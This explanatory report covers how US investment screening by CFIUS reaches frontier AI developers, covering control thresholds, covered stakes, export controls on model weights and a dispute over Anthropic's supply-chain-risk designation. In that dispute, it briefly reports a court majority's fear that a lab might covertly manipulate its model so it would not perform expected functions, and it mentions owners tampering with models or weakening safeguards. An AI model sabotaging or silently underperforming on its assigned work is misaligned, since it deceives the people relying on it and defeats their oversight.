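# How investment screening limits who may own and control frontier AI developers

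## What investment screening is and why it reaches AI developers

Investment screening is government review of investments, usually foreign ones, for risks to national security. The government can block a deal, allow it with conditions, or undo it after it closes. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body chaired by the Treasury Secretary, conducts the US reviews. Presidents have stopped deals involving aerospace parts, wind farms and semiconductors after CFIUS reviews. Screening now also affects frontier AI developers, or labs, which are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Labs need enormous amounts of capital, some of which foreign investors want to supply, and they hold technology and personal data that rival governments want.

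In investment screening, officials who review a stake in a lab try to work out what that particular investor could learn or do once the deal closes. They do not decide whether the lab's models are safe for the public.

### Ownership, access and control

An investor in a lab may gain a share of the profits, access to the technology, or power over the company's decisions, often but not always together. Suppose a sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund that a state owns) buys 3% of a lab. If it gets only shares, it has a passive stake. It makes money when the lab does well, but it has only public information about the lab. If the contract also entitles it to technical briefings, or lets its engineers work beside the lab's researchers, it has access. If it can appoint a director or veto a change of strategy, it has some power over decisions. Enough of that power counts as control in US law,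 even when the investor holds far less than half of the shares.

Profits are the least worrying of these, because a dividend gives a foreign shareholder no secrets and no vote. Still, a lab that must raise new money every year may listen to a large shareholder with no formal rights, because that shareholder can decline to fund the next round. Who the investor is also matters. Hrishi Hari, a lawyer at the firm Dechert, described to the regulatory news service MLex (2026) a minority investor in a US chip company who has no influence over the board and no sensitive data, but who has built up a major position in the Chinese semiconductor industry over several years. CFIUS will want to know how the holdings fit together, even if the US stake looks harmless on paper.

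Access is a bigger problem for a lab than for most companies, because so much of what a lab owns is information. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model, and can train it further to remove its safeguards. Research methods are harder to copy all at once, but researchers can reveal much of what they know in conversation, such as which training runs failed and how the team prepared its data. Labs also hold sensitive user data, because people tell chatbots about their health, jobs and legal troubles, and companies paste in source code. The fear that an adversary might use personal information for blackmail is one of the older reasons for screening.

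US reviewers have been expanding their ability to judge this kind of risk. In 2025 the Treasury set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to study the technology of companies under review. Its staff assess what the technology can do, how easily it could move elsewhere and what a foreign buyer would learn from access to it, according to the law firm Kirkland's *CFIUS at 50* (2026). In the most recent presidential order, issued in January 2026, President Trump told HieFo, a Chinese-controlled company, to give up semiconductor assets it had bought in 2024 from EMCORE, a New Jersey firm. MLex reported that CFIUS had identified risks from access to EMCORE's intellectual property, know-how and expertise, as well as a risk that the buyer would divert chips away from the United States. Such an order can recover production equipment but not what the buyer has already learned.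 If a buyer gained access to model weights, the loss could be close to total on the first day.

Control raises different worries, because whoever controls a lab decides when to release a model, how much to test it first, which uses to forbid in the terms of service, and how much to spend on security and safety research. A hostile owner could weaken safeguards on purpose, and an owner who wanted faster returns could cut testing short. Keeping an investor's staff away from the model weights prevents neither, because the investor could still vote to release a model early.

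The remedies differ for the same reason. A government can limit an investor's access by demanding information barriers or restricting visits, and it can limit the investor's control by taking away votes. Kirkland notes that CFIUS's annual report for 2025 was the first to mention proxy agreements, in which a person acceptable to the committee exercises the foreign investor's governance rights. The investor keeps its economic stake but becomes passive, so a government can separate ownership of a company from control of it.

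### How the US power grew

CFIUS dates from 1975, when it did little more than observe foreign investment. It rested on executive orders, and neither the committee nor the President had a special power to stop a purchase on security grounds. In 1988, Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which wrote the review process into law and allowed the President to block acquisitions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), concern over Japanese companies' purchases of US defense-related firms largely drove the change.

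The next reform came in 2007, after a controversy over a United Arab Emirates company's proposal to buy the commercial operations of six US ports. Congress responded with the Foreign Investment and National Security Act, which established CFIUS itself in law. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, CFIUS had already begun to consider national security concerns beyond the defense industry.

The 2018 reform matters most for AI. Congress had become concerned about investors with ties to foreign governments, above all China's, and about stakes too small to bring control. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act extended review to certain non-controlling but more than passive investments in companies that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data ("TID US businesses"). Before 2018, an investor who took a small stake to see a company's technology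 could largely stay outside the committee's reach. Under the reform, such access became a ground for review in itself. An AI lab might now be covered because its models count as critical technology or because it holds its users' personal data.

CFIUS reviewed 347 filings in 2025, and presidents have prohibited 11 transactions in total, most of them in the past decade. Investors from Japan and the United Arab Emirates, the countries behind the earlier alarms, now file regularly. Along with Canadian investors, they accounted for the most distinct deals among the full-length notices filed in 2025, by Kirkland's count. Chinese investors filed more notices than those from any of these countries, but many were resubmissions of deals already filed.

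Britain, China and most members of the European Union have since adopted similar screening laws. China used its powers to block the US company Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer with Chinese founders. MLex, drawing on a Dechert report on 11 countries and regions, describes a common trend toward lower screening thresholds, wider definitions of "investment" and "control", and a view of security that includes data, supply chains and advanced technology.

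### Other tools that look like screening

Governments have several other ways to restrict a lab on security grounds, and news coverage often conflates them. The simplest way to tell them apart is by what triggers the measure, since screening requires an investor and a transaction.

Unlike investment screening, export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software and technology to foreign countries or foreign people regardless of who owns the company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new models from Anthropic, the San Francisco lab that makes the Claude models. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that Anthropic took both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. No shares had been sold, and the order restricted only access to the models. It affected ordinary users, who would not have been subject to an investment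 review.

Merger control also applies to transactions, but the authorities review them for their effect on competition. Two American labs that wanted to merge would have to satisfy the antitrust agencies but not CFIUS, while a foreign buyer might have to satisfy both. Companies that want classified contracts need a facility clearance, which includes a separate test of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company can need that clearance even if it has sold no shares. Procurement bans govern what the government itself buys, so a banned lab loses a customer but keeps the same shareholders.

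US law treats screening as a backstop to other laws. Before blocking a deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might take action that threatens national security, and must also find that no other law provides "adequate and appropriate authority" to deal with the risk. In theory, then, the case for a block is weaker if an export control would solve the problem. But Hari sees the White House using "different instruments at different times to achieve its objectives", and describes national security regulation as an increasingly integrated system. A foreign investor in a lab therefore has reason to watch all of these tools. Each still has its own legal test and route to court, so mistaking one for another leads to bad predictions.

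### The Anthropic "supply chain risk" designation

In early 2026 the US government labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and some web pages wrongly attribute the label to CFIUS. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, made the designation under procurement law. There was no foreign buyer and no transaction for CFIUS to review.

The confusion is understandable. The Secretary of Defense is one of the nine members of CFIUS. The committee also draws its powers from the Defense Production Act, which Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic for a different purpose, to compel the company to supply its services. The "supply-chain risk" label also suggests foreign ties because, as Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, it more typically goes to companies with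 suspected ties to adversarial governments.

The actual dispute was over terms of use. The department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, on February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The department's security agency had previously granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

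Anthropic sued on March 9, in two courts, because the department had relied on two statutes. The California case concerned a law that lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The law defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded the statute, which does not allow the Secretary to order all defense contractors to shun a company. She also noted it was undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once the department has deployed it, which removed the main technical ground for calling the company a danger. She set aside the designation and the order to contractors.

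The government won the other case a month later, on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform national security functions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading of a supply chain security law seems strong, since stating limits in a contract is quite different from planting a hidden fault. The majority gave more weight to the military's need for a model it can rely on.

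Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), while the wider measures that Judge Lin struck down remain void. The two results are compatible under the statutes but harder to reconcile under the Constitution, because the Washington court rejected free speech and due process claims much like those that succeeded in California. The government's appeal in California was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full Washington court on October 13 to rehear its case, and the request was still undecided on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court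 would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The case did not involve foreign investment, but it shows why control of a lab matters. The dispute was about who decides what a model may do. Anthropic's management made that decision, and the government treated it as a matter of national security. If a foreign shareholder had held a veto over the same terms of use, the government could have acted against the shareholding itself.

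Prospective foreign investors in a lab need to know which stakes the government can review and what it does about the ones that worry it. States that keep one another's money and engineers out of their labs may still need to cooperate on the safety of what those labs build. It is unclear whether screening makes that cooperation easier or harder, or whether several states could ever own a lab together.

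## Which stakes in a US AI developer can be reviewed

CFIUS's power to review a foreign stake in a US lab depends more on the rights that come with the shares than on the number of shares. An investor can have control with a 7% holding or lack it with 20%.

The test is in part 800 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which includes many short examples about imaginary companies. These examples are the best public guide to the rules because CFIUS keeps its cases confidential.

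### Is the investor a foreign person?

A "foreign person" is a foreign national, a foreign government, a foreign entity, or any entity that one of these controls. A fund incorporated in Delaware is therefore a foreign person if a foreign ministry controls it. Under the definitions on the trade-law site CustomsMobile, a company headquartered abroad is not a foreign entity if it can show that US nationals ultimately own most of its equity. It is still a foreign person if a foreign shareholder controls it.

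Under investment screening rules, a foreign national is any individual who is not a US national, so an immigrant with a green card counts as foreign no matter how long they have lived in the United States. If that immigrant controls an investment firm, the firm is foreign too. Export controls, by contrast, do not treat permanent residents as foreign.

### Does the investor gain control?

Control is the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters", whether or not the investor uses it. The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR) lists such matters, including selling the company's main assets, approving its budget, ending significant contracts, choosing new lines of business and appointing senior managers. At an AI lab, a veto over the annual computing budget or the contract with the main cloud provider would probably count as control.

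In the regulation's examples, a private equity fund with 7% of the votes and the right to terminate significant contracts has control, and so does an investor with 9% that can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control, as long as its other rights are standard minority protections, such as a right to buy new shares to avoid dilution. An investor with 20% that has irrevocably agreed to stay passive does not have control either. But CFIUS can still review a purchase as a control deal if the promise to stay passive is temporary. In an example from CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301 Transactions that are covered control transactions*, a foreign company buys half the votes in a US business and agrees not to use them for ten years.

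Stakes held by investors who act together are counted together. For example, five foreign investors with 10% each control the company if they vote as a bloc, but not if they have no arrangement with one another.

A purchase that leaves a foreign investor with 10% or less of the votes is not a control deal, whatever the price, as long as the investor holds the shares solely as a passive investment. This means the investor must have no plan to exercise control and must get no board seat, technical access or say in decisions. The right to appoint even one director is enough to lose the exemption. Above 10%, CFIUS looks at what powers the investor actually has.

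### Smaller stakes with access or influence

If the investor gains no control, review depends on whether the lab is a TID US business. A lab qualifies on any one of three grounds (technology, infrastructure or data), according to the text on FindLaw.

A lab with a popular chatbot probably qualifies because of the sensitive data it holds, whatever the legal status of its models. Such data includes identifiable health information and financial data that could reveal hardship. The company must have held such data on more than a million people at some point in the past year, or aim to do so as part of its main business. A lab that tailors products to military or intelligence agencies can qualify with far fewer users. The category for private messages fits chatbots poorly because it covers services with a primary purpose of letting users communicate with one another.

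What the investor receives then decides the matter. Under FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, CFIUS can review a non-controlling stake of any size in a TID US business if it brings any of the following:

- access to material non-public technical information
- a seat on the board, an observer's place, or the right to nominate a director
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in decisions about critical technologies, critical infrastructure or US citizens' sensitive data.

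In the standard example, a foreign company's stake in a US business can be reviewed even though it is only 4%, because the foreign company may send someone to observe board meetings. Giving advice also counts as involvement in the company's decisions, so an investor falls under review if the company must consult it before licensing a critical technology. Financial results and a bare notice that the company has finished a prototype do not count as technical information.

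The definition of technical information covers only knowledge of critical infrastructure and what someone would need to develop or make a critical technology. Suppose a lab is a TID US business only because of its user data. An investor with no board role and no say over data could receive detailed briefings on how the lab trains its models, and CFIUS could not review the stake. Whether CFIUS can review a small shareholder's access to such a lab's secrets therefore depends on whether the lab's models count as critical technology, and that depends on export controls.

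### Exceptions for allied investors and for funds

CFIUS currently lists four excepted foreign states: Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It cannot review a qualifying investor from these countries taking a non-controlling stake, even if the stake comes with an observer's seat or technical access. It can still review a deal that gives the investor control.

An investor based in London must also meet conditions on its directors and owners to qualify for the exemption. At least 75% of its directors and board observers must be nationals only of the United States or excepted states. Foreign shareholders with 10% or more must also come from excepted states or, if they are companies, be based there or in the United States. Owners from the United States or excepted states must together hold at least 80% of the investor if it is unlisted, or a majority if it is listed. An investor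 that stops meeting some of these conditions within three years of the deal loses its exemption for that deal. Britain's overseas territories are not on the list of excepted states, so a Cayman Islands fund cannot rely on the British exception. France, Germany, Japan and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list either.

The exception for funds is open to investors from any country. Foreign investors often reach start-ups as limited partners, who put money into a fund without managing it. Under eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, a foreign limited partner can sit on the fund's advisory board without bringing its indirect stake under review. This applies only if the fund is exclusively managed by a general partner who is not a foreign person, and the limited partner has no power over investment decisions, cannot dismiss the general partner, and has no access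 to a portfolio company's technical information. According to the law firm Covington (2023), CFIUS confirmed that it can require details of every foreign limited partner in a transaction, even if the fund has promised them confidentiality.

### When the parties must file in advance

Most filings are voluntary, although CFIUS can open a review of an unreported deal years later. Two rules make filing mandatory, one for foreign state investors and one for critical technology.

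The rule for state investors applies when a foreign investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a TID US business and a single foreign government holds at least 49% of the votes in that investor. Excepted states are exempt. Indirect holdings count, and a small change in them can decide whether the rule applies. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* gives the example of a government that owns 75% of a company that owns 51% of the investor. The government's interest in the investor is 75%, because the regulation treats a parent company as owning all of its subsidiary. If the middle company owns 49% instead, it is no longer a parent, and the government's interest drops to 36.75% (75% of 49%), below the 49% threshold. If the investor is a fund run by a general partner, only the government's interest in the general partner counts. A state could therefore supply nearly all of an independently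 managed fund's money without triggering this rule.

The critical technology rule has no minimum stake. Under eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, the parties to a reviewable deal must file if the lab develops a critical technology that it would need US authorization to export to the investor. The same test applies to the investor's owners. In one example, exports to the buyer's home country need no license, but the parties must file because a national of another country owns 25% of the buyer and exports to that country do need one.

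Most exceptions to export licensing do not affect this test. A few do, including one for encryption products that exempts many ordinary software companies from filing under this rule. Excepted investors and funds under suitable US management do not have to file under it either. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) still advised companies in September to analyze their critical technologies early in a deal.

The parties must file at least 30 days before completion. In 2023 CFIUS issued guidance on which date counts as completion when a deal has several stages, and Covington warned that the guidance could affect some venture financings. Filing at least 30 days before the first transfer of shares is safest.

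### The export-control status of model weights

According to eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies*, "critical technologies" covers weapons, nuclear items, certain pathogens and toxins, and items that the Commerce Department lists and controls for particular reasons, including regional stability. It also covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that Commerce controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce can also require an export license because of who a customer is or what the customer might do with a product, but that requirement alone does not make the product critical.

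The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, first added model weights to the Commerce Department's control list, as entry 4E091. The entry left out open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 computational operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed the license requirement for weights in the regional stability section of the export regulations, so weights under this entry fit the definition of a critical technology.

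The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to apply it. Commerce told GAO, the auditing office of Congress, that the announcement had only begun the rescission and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rescission was complete, though many accounts have treated the rule as already rescinded. The law firm Pillsbury considers the rule still in effect and warns companies that the government has five years to bring a case over a violation.

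BIS has been slow to complete the repeal. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier reported that BIS's regulatory plan called for a formal rescission by the end of the fiscal year in September. Unless BIS has since completed the repeal, the entry for model weights remains on the list, but the government does not enforce it.

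The CFIUS test is whether the lab would need a license to export its technology to the investor, and a policy of not enforcing the export rule is neither a license nor one of the exceptions that count. Under a literal reading, a lab with a large enough closed model develops a critical technology, and many foreign investors would have to file before taking even a small stake with an observer's seat. CFIUS might not insist on a filing, since the same administration has disowned the export rule, but a cautious investor would file anyway.

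### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order that led Anthropic to take its two models offline was a June 12 letter from Commerce that cited two powers other than the entry for weights, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 1758, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used this power before, according to an export control expert cited by the Miami Herald. The other was section 744.22(b), a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict all foreign persons worldwide.

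Allied countries got no special treatment, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that their businesses and governments lost access without warning. A British investor could have been exempt from review when buying a small stake in Anthropic, while British customers could not use its newest models.

The order's weakest point was its claim that using a model amounts to an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the weights or source code. BIS itself said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on a huge number of its answers. But export rules do not treat showing a foreign national a program's machine-readable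 form as an export of its source code, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay's argument is persuasive for ordinary users, but it does not help an investor whose engineers handle the weights, because the essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). A court might have disagreed, because Section 1758 provides for an interagency process to identify emerging technologies. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had already sued, arguing that Commerce exceeded its authority.

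The order no longer applies. On June 26 Commerce dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The following week it withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. "A license is no longer required", Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks in its models and address them, according to DW.

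The order may have changed Anthropic's screening status for those few weeks. The restriction on military-intelligence users would not have made the models a critical technology, but a control under section 1758 arguably would. There is no public sign that CFIUS took that view. If it did, an investor that signed a binding agreement in mid-June might have had to file even if the deal closed after Commerce withdrew the order, because the duty to file depends on whether the technology was critical at an early point in the deal, such as signing. The order did not apply to other labs' models and does not affect deals that investors sign now.

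### A state fund buys into a lab

Suppose a US lab is worth $400 billion and runs a popular chatbot, whose user data makes the lab a TID US business. A sovereign wealth fund is wholly owned by a state that is not on the list of excepted foreign states.

The fund first buys 3% for $12 billion. The shares carry no votes, and the fund gets no board role, technical information or say in decisions. CFIUS has no jurisdiction over this purchase, regardless of the price.

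A year later the lab lets the fund send an observer to board meetings. The fund still owns 3%, but the new right makes its holding an investment that CFIUS can review. The rule for state investors does not apply, because the stake is far below 25%. The parties must file only if the lab has a critical technology that it would need a license to export to the fund's home country. If the lab's model weights are the only technology that might qualify, whether the parties must file depends on the unenforced 2025 entry.

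The fund then buys voting shares carrying 25% of the votes, which would cost about $100 billion at the same valuation, and gains the right to appoint a director. The parties must file at least 30 days before completion, even if the lab has no critical technology. CFIUS would also consider whether the fund controls the lab. A quarter of the votes and one director might not amount to control, but a veto over the budget probably would. If the fund held 24.9% of the votes, the filing rule for state investors would not apply, although CFIUS could still review the deal.

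If the fund buys more shares but gains no new rights after CFIUS has cleared its observer's seat, the purchase is not a new investment for CFIUS to review. CFIUS would have jurisdiction only if the extra votes could give the fund control, which might happen at 25% if no other shareholder held nearly as much.

### What escapes review

CFIUS reviews foreign interests in existing US businesses. A foreign company that sets up a new lab in San Francisco, hires its own researchers and buys its own equipment has not acquired a US business, so CFIUS cannot review the founding. It could review the deal if American founders had already incorporated the company, hired staff and rented an office before a foreign investor took control. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people in Congress worry about Chinese investments in new operations because CFIUS cannot review them. CFIUS also cannot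 review a stake in a lab abroad that only licenses technology to American customers and supports them remotely, because such a lab is not a US business under FindLaw's *§ 31.800.252 U.S. business*.

Loans matter because most commercial labs carry unusually heavy debts relative to their income, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. A foreign bank can lend to a lab and take its assets as security without review. CFIUS can review the loan if a default could give the lender control, or certain rights in a TID US business. It can also treat a loan as an equity investment if the terms resemble one. In one example, a foreign bank's loan to a TID US business is reviewable because it gives the bank a right to dividends and one of fifteen board seats. Start-ups often borrow through notes that convert into shares, and for these CFIUS considers how soon the notes could convert and whether the lender can trigger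 the conversion.

Commercial contracts usually fall outside the test as well. In one example from the regulations, a foreign company agrees to buy a US manufacturer's entire annual output of armored personnel carriers, and the deal does not count as a control transaction. By the same reasoning, a foreign customer can sign a very large contract for access to a lab's models. A foreign cloud company could also host those models without owning any shares in the lab, even though some of its staff might be able to access the weights.

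Technology licenses and software sales leave a larger gap. A foreign company can license a US firm's military manufacturing technology, or buy its proprietary software, without acquiring a US business. A sale of model weights alone looks much like the software example, so a lab could apparently sell a copy of its most valuable asset without CFIUS having any power over the sale. Export controls would have to stop it, but the government has chosen not to enforce the specific control on weights.

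A foreign company that recruits a lab's researchers one by one does not acquire a business, and the same is probably true if it hires a whole team at once. But under the regulations, staff, technology, facilities and customer lists count as a US business when a buyer takes them together. If a foreign company hired most of a lab's researchers and licensed its models on the same day, CFIUS could argue that the company had in effect bought the lab. CFIUS can also review an arrangement that the parties structured to evade the law.

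## How US reviews are decided, and what past decisions show

Congress sets deadlines for CFIUS reviews, but difficult cases often overrun them. The sovereign wealth fund from the earlier example, which holds 3% of a US lab, now wants to send an observer to board meetings. The fund and the lab can file either a declaration, typically no longer than five pages, or a full notice, which describes the parties and the deal in depth.

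### From filing to decision

CFIUS has 30 days to assess a declaration. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review on its own authority, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion. If it asks for a notice, the parties have lost about a month. The law firm Paul Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026) therefore suggests that parties in a hurry may do better to start with a notice if the deal involves critical technology, sensitive data or foreign government ownership. The fund's stake in the lab involves at least two of these.

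A notice starts a 45-day review. If CFIUS needs longer, it opens an investigation of up to 45 more days, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If the deal would give a foreign government control of the lab, CFIUS must investigate unless it determines that the deal will not harm national security.

At the end of the investigation, CFIUS can clear the deal, with or without conditions, or refer it to the President, who has 15 days to decide. Only the President can prohibit a deal or order an investor to sell, and the President must announce the decision publicly. Most parties who expect to lose withdraw before that point.

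These stages add up to 105 days, or 120 with the extension, but the clock starts only when CFIUS accepts the notice. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) tells clients to expect a notice to add three and a half to five months to a deal, including two to four weeks to prepare the filing. When time runs out, the parties often withdraw the notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. Government shutdowns also suspend the deadlines, and three funding lapses between October 2025 and April 2026 did so for more than 120 days in total. A lab raising money for its next training run may not be able to wait months for one investor.

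### How CFIUS weighs the risk

*Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the three parts of the analysis as threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat concerns the investor, vulnerability concerns what the US business has that someone could exploit, and consequence is the harm to national security if this investor exploited that vulnerability.

In judging the threat, CFIUS asks whether an investor has shown the intent and capability to harm the United States. It also considers the investor's ties to third parties, any business in sanctioned countries, and repeated purchases in one sector. Other factors are government control of the investor and its home country's record on weapons proliferation and counter-terrorism. An investor from a friendly country can therefore look threatening because of its owners or partners. CSIS gives the example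 of a German pharmaceutical company that proposed to buy another German company with US operations. CFIUS flagged the deal because the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese investment firm.

A frontier lab would score high on vulnerability regardless of the investor, because of its model weights, user data and any government work. In July 2026, CFIUS published a matrix of eight kinds of elevated risk, and several closely fit a lab. Technology transfer would cover a leak of weights or training methods, product integrity would cover tampering with a model, and supply assurance would cover an owner who stopped serving the US government.

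The statute lists factors for judging a deal's consequences, such as its effects on defense production and US technological leadership. A 2022 executive order directed CFIUS to consider cybersecurity, sensitive data, patterns of investment across an industry, and US technological leadership in sectors including AI. Neither the statute nor the order weights these factors. An investor can learn from the matrix what concerns CFIUS, but not how much access to a lab would be too much. CFIUS also gives no advisory opinions, so what its staff say before a filing does not bind it.

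### Clearance, secrecy and the courts

When CFIUS clears a deal, the parties receive a "safe harbor". Neither the committee nor the President will review the deal again unless, for example, the parties misstated something material or materially breached a mitigation agreement. Parties who never file do not get this protection, and neither do parties who receive only an "unable to conclude" response to a declaration. Many investors therefore file even when the law does not require it.

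CFIUS must keep the parties' information confidential, including the fact that they filed. Outsiders usually learn of a case only if the President issues an order, a party discloses it or someone leaks it. A private lab could take money from a foreign fund after a long investigation, and the public might never hear of it. The public cases are therefore a poor sample, because they overrepresent prohibitions and companies preparing to list their shares, which have to tell investors about regulatory risks.

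The courts offer only a narrow check. In the leading case, *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), President Obama had ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell wind farm projects it had bought in Oregon near a Navy training site. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the statute barred it from reviewing the merits of the President's decision, but that it could hear a due process claim. It ruled that the government should have given Ralls the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to respond before taking its property.

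An investor that receives an order over its stake in a lab can demand to see the unclassified reasons and dispute them, but it cannot ask a judge to decide that the investment was safe. If the important evidence is classified, the investor may not learn why it lost. Since 2018, challenges have had to go directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

### The 2025 figures

CFIUS received 347 filings in 2025, up from 325 in 2024 but well below the peak of 440 in 2022, according to its annual report.

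| Filings in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| **Declarations** | **140** |
| Cleared | 92 |
| CFIUS asked for a full notice | 36 |
| CFIUS could not reach a conclusion | 11 |
| Withdrawn | 1 |
| **Notices** | **207** |
| Went to investigation | 114 |
| Withdrawn | 61 |
| Withdrawn and filed again | 51 |
| Withdrawn and abandoned | 10 |
| Cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| Prohibited by the President | 2 |

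Some notices appear in more than one row. The parties abandoned ten deals, three of them for commercial reasons. In the other seven, either CFIUS had found no conditions that would remove the risk or the parties had refused the conditions it offered.

CFIUS says it cleared 67% of transactions in the first stage, meaning the 30-day assessment or the 45-day review. The share of raw filings is lower. CFIUS cleared 92 declarations, and at most 90 notices ended in the first 45 days without a withdrawal, for a combined total of at most about 52% of the 347 filings. CFIUS probably counts each deal once in its percentage, while the total of 347 counts a deal again when the parties refile it. CFIUS's percentage also leaves out days lost to shutdowns. The share of notices that went to investigation, 55%, is a better guide to how long an investor's own case might take.

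Over five years, CFIUS approved more than 90% of the transactions it reviewed, according to the Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). This rate overstates how freely foreign investors can buy US companies, because lawyers steer clients away from hopeless deals and investors give up board seats or technical access before they file. Most of the 2025 withdrawals came after CFIUS had told the parties that their deal posed a national security risk, so many of the eventual approvals may have followed a change of terms.

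Law firms disagree about whether the pattern of CFIUS decisions is changing. Paul Weiss sees signs of more "binary outcomes", with fewer deals cleared on conditions and more either cleared outright or stopped. It compares 2023, when CFIUS required mitigation in about 21% of distinct transactions, with 2025, when it did so for 12% of notices. But these are shares of different totals, as the firm acknowledges. As a share of notices, the fall is much smaller, from about 15% (35 cases) to 12%. The numbers better fit the reading in Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, which finds "more continuity than change" and points out that there were 25 mitigation cases in both 2024 and 2025.

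CFIUS also looks for deals that the parties did not report, known as non-notified transactions. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible ones, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for filings in nine. Its sources include tips, classified reporting, news articles and commercial databases. Large funding rounds at frontier labs attract so much press coverage that CFIUS would be unlikely to miss a foreign investor's sizeable stake. It might more easily overlook a small stake held through several funds.

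These figures don't show how CFIUS treats AI labs, because the report sorts companies by standard industry codes and none of the codes it lists is for AI developers. A deal involving a lab might be counted among the 20 notices for software publishers, the 12 for scientific research services, or under another code. The report also doesn't break down outcomes by the investor's country. It shows that investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 18 notices in 2025, but not how many of those deals CFIUS cleared, or on what conditions.

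### The decisions closest to AI

Presidents have prohibited 11 transactions, none of which was an investment in a frontier lab. A 2020 order was directed at ByteDance, a Chinese company that now builds large AI models, but it concerned ByteDance's purchase of an app that became part of TikTok. The decisions most relevant to AI involve chips, and some of them never reached the President.

President Trump blocked Broadcom's bid of about $117 billion for Qualcomm, a US designer of phone chips, in March 2018. The bid was hostile, and Broadcom, then based in Singapore, had nominated its own candidates for Qualcomm's board. CFIUS ordered Qualcomm to postpone its shareholder meeting before the companies had agreed to a deal. A Treasury official explained in a letter that Broadcom might cut Qualcomm's long-term research, which would weaken the US position in 5G mobile networks and leave an opening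 for Chinese companies such as Huawei.

In that case, the government was mainly worried about how a new owner might affect the pace of research, not about spying or sabotage. The same reasoning could apply to a lab. If a foreign shareholder wanted a lab to spend less on research, or to delay more capable models to test them for longer, CFIUS could treat that as a threat to US technological leadership, even if the shareholder's reason was safety.

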